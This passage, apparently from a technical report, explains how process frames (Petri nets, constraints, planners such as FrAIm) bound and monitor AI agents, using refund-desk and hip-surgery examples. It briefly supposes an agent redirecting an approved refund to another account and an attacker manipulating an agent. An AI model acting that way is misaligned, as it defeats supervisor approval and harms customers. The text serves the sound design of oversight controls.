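The choice of tools in the net's alphabet matters as much as the order the net imposes on them. Suppose the frame also covers a tool M, which changes the account that receives the refund. In the trace ⟨V, L, A, M, R, N⟩, the supervisor approves a refund to one account and the agent then sends it to another. The net accepts this trace because its projection onto the net's alphabet is still ⟨A, R⟩. To rule the trace out, the designer can add M to the alphabet and allow M only before A.

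The designer can also ban a tool by including it in the net's alphabet but giving the net no transition for it. If C, the store credit tool, is handled this way, the net rejects every trace that contains C. The designer can thus give a procedure a closed-world reading for chosen tools and an open-world reading for the others.

### What to fix and what to leave open

Alman, Maggi and colleagues (2023) judge procedures to be better suited to structured work, such as an automated manufacturing line, and constraints to be better suited to flexible work that depends on expert knowledge, such as managing a natural disaster. Most real processes lie between the two.

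*Towards a Multi-Model Paradigm for Business Process Management*, by Alman, Maggi and colleagues, describes how the Dreyer Foundation handles funding applications with software driven by a fully declarative model, a DCR graph. Most of the process follows a fixed order, and the model proved so complex that researchers drew a hybrid alternative. In the hybrid, a Petri net covers the application process and a set of constraints covers the reviews, which have no fixed first or last step but must include at least one registered decision. The hybrid is simpler partly because it omits the original's rules about which reviewer handles which applications and its requirement of three days between two reviews.

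The best evidence for fixing part of an agent's work is Kang and colleagues' telecom result, but it comes from a single study, and the workflow guided the agent rather than forcing it. The main reason to fix a part that has few legitimate variants is convenience, because a short diagram can show them all.

If the law prescribes a complete sequence of steps, the organisation has to follow it. But many legal rules only require one step to come before another, such as getting a permit before starting construction, and a precedence constraint is enough for those.

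The case for fixing the steps around an irreversible action rests on the judgement that a mistake would do more harm than a delay. A wrong payment, for example, is usually worse than a late one. This supports strict rules, but not necessarily a fixed sequence. In Lim and colleagues' banking tests, a precedence constraint protected customers' data better than a state machine did.

Some evidence supports leaving part of a process open when its steps can legitimately be done in many orders. The same state machine made most models less successful, and the workflow mined from Dutch building permits would have stopped legitimate applications. The argument from unforeseen cases is harder to test because nobody can list such cases in advance. It also supports constraints only where the agent is likely to handle a surprise well, so applying it requires a judgement about the agent.

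### Planning inside a frame

A frame determines which runs are acceptable, but the agent still has to find one. A language model usually builds a run one call at a time. An automated planner instead takes an initial state, a goal, and a list of possible actions with their effects, and searches for a complete sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

*FrAIm*, by Wittlinger, Acitelli and colleagues, presents a tool that applies planning to process frames. The user supplies Petri nets, Declare constraints and, optionally, the beginning of a run. The planner cannot change that beginning and must find the lowest-cost continuation that brings the nets to their final states and satisfies the constraints. For the refund frame, the continuation after ⟨V, L, A, R⟩ would be ⟨N⟩.

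The planner penalizes only violations, not actions. If the run has already broken a specification, or no continuation can satisfy all of them, the planner can reset the broken one to its initial state and add a violation penalty, so that the run can still finish. However, a reset also restores used-up allowances. After a second refund breaks the net's limit, a reset would let the agent get another approval and pay a third refund without a further penalty. FrAIm can instead discard a permanently broken constraint.

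The same method can test a frame for contradictions. If it starts without a partial run and the lowest-penalty plan still has a penalty above zero, every complete run breaks the frame. In one demonstration with seven constraints, the lowest penalty was 12. FrAIm assigns a penalty of 3 to every violation, so even the best run contained four violations. A uniform penalty suits the refund desk poorly because it treats a payment without approval as no worse than a missing notice.

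FrAIm's run times depended more on the number of states a net can reach than on the net's size. With up to seven constraints, a net with 36 transitions took at most 1.5 seconds, while one with 25 transitions took 19 to 25 seconds. The largest net, with 95 transitions, took 48 to 65 seconds.

### Adding data and time

*Supporting Autonomous Process Execution within a Multi-Perspective Constraint Frame via Numeric Planning* (Wittlinger, Acitelli and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to rules about data and deadlines. Numeric planning adds variables for quantities such as times and doses. The program converts each net and constraint into an automaton whose transitions can test data values and a clock, and every action advances all the automata together. The user can set a separate penalty for violating each specification, and waiting also carries a penalty.

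One example is the treatment of a patient with a broken hip. A net gives the usual course of treatment, and three constraints add detail. If the patient's temperature is at most 37 °C, surgery must follow within 36 hours of the assessment. A patient who weighs 100 kg or more needs at least 100 micrograms of anaesthetic, given at least two hours before surgery. No X-ray may come after the decision to operate.

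Suppose the hospital assesses a patient with a temperature of 37 °C, decides on surgery four hours later and takes an X-ray at hour 16. The X-ray breaks the third constraint, and the planner cannot remove it from the record, so one violation is unavoidable. The rest of the plan must include surgery by hour 36 to avoid a second violation. The plan then continues with pain relief and physiotherapy until the patient can go home.

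Wittlinger and colleagues measured run times on artificial frames. They combined four nets of 13 activities, each net more parallel than the last, with sets of one, three, five or seven constraints. The constraints had data conditions, time conditions or both, and the runs already under way had up to four actions. The researchers ran each of the resulting 336 configurations five times on a computer with 16 GB of memory.

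Most of the time went into grounding, which expands the general description of the problem into all the concrete actions the planner may need. Grounding took about 2 seconds for the simplest frames and up to 34 for the most complex. The search itself averaged at most 1.12 seconds. Half a minute is acceptable for a hospital planning a patient's treatment, but slow for an agent that must replan mid-conversation. The tests also don't show how the method would perform with fifty rules.

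The penalties for violations and waiting need to be chosen carefully. In these tests, a violation carried a penalty of 1,000 and each unit of waiting a penalty of 10. If the unit is an hour, as in the hip example, the planner would break a rule rather than wait more than 100 hours for permission to act. Wittlinger and colleagues also note that the planner may avoid triggering a constraint to avoid the wait. This is harmless if the agent controls the trigger, but a plan cannot keep a patient's temperature above 37 °C to avoid the deadline for surgery.

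### Proposing a course instead of refusing a call

A planner can add the notification that is due after a refund, which a monitor that only vetoes actions cannot do. If ordinary software carries out the plan, the notification no longer depends on the language model. The cost-based monitor that Alman and colleagues built for clinical guidelines falls between a monitor that only vetoes and a planner, because it only recommends actions.

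However, a plan provides less certainty than a veto. The 2026 planner treats the process as deterministic, so a plan that includes A works only if the supervisor approves. If the supervisor refuses, the system has to detect this and plan again. Because the planner may break a rule when the plan that breaks it scores best, the shop still needs a gate for the rules that must never be broken.

A planner also needs a goal, because without one its optimal plan for a new refund request would be to do nothing. In *Autonomy in Business Process Execution*, Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues argue that process models usually leave goals implicit and that autonomous agents need them stated formally. At the refund desk, a language model could judge whether the claim is valid and, if it is, add the goal existence(R). With that goal, the planner would return ⟨A, R, N⟩ after ⟨V, L⟩. Neither planning paper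 tests a language model in this role.

### More notations and hidden interactions

Whoever maintains a hybrid has to understand Petri nets, constraints and the rule for combining them. This may not be easy, since experience with workflows hardly helped people read constraints in the reading experiments. Calvanese and colleagues add that practitioners cannot be expected to know the finer distinctions in agent research, and that many would call any tool with a language model an agent.

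Hidden dependencies can also arise between a procedure and a constraint. Suppose the shop adds response(S, A), so that every check of the delivery status must be followed by an approval. The net allows only one approval, so the agent can no longer check the delivery status after getting it. The employee who maintains the net may never look at the new rule. Alman and colleagues suggest stating such a restriction in an additional specification, which makes it visible without changing what the frame permits.

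### Several agents under one frame

A frame can apply to each agent separately, to a group of agents or to the whole process. If a single agent makes all the decisions in the process, it can be made responsible for the entire frame. If several agents make decisions, each may see only part of what the others do.

Suppose a shop has one agent that pays refunds and another that writes to customers. The constraint response(R, N) covers the whole process, but the writing agent cannot see R. The shop can split the rule in two: the paying agent must message the writing agent after every refund, and the writing agent must notify the customer after every message it receives. If a notice is missing, the shop can tell from the records which agent failed. But if the message is lost in transit, the customer is not notified even though both agents followed their rules.

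Calvanese and colleagues mention spending limits as another rule that an organisation can divide among agents. If a shop's four agents may together refund $10,000 a day, the shop can give each a limit of $2,500. The agents then cannot exceed the total, but one may have to refuse a valid refund while the others have money left. The alternative is to route all payments through a central system, which can enforce the overall limit and also require two people to approve each payment.

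Calvanese and colleagues point out in their manifesto that local limits also reduce the damage an agent can do if an attacker manipulates it, because the agent has only the information and powers it needs.

Dividing the rules does not settle who is liable when something goes wrong. The manifesto describes a "responsibility gap" in which the fault might lie with the software developer, the organisation that set the frame, the company that supplied the model, or the way several agents interacted. The gap widens if agents can modify themselves, because their behaviour may drift from the original design. A trace can show that the paying agent sent no message, but not whether the shop, the developer or the model's supplier should compensate the customer.
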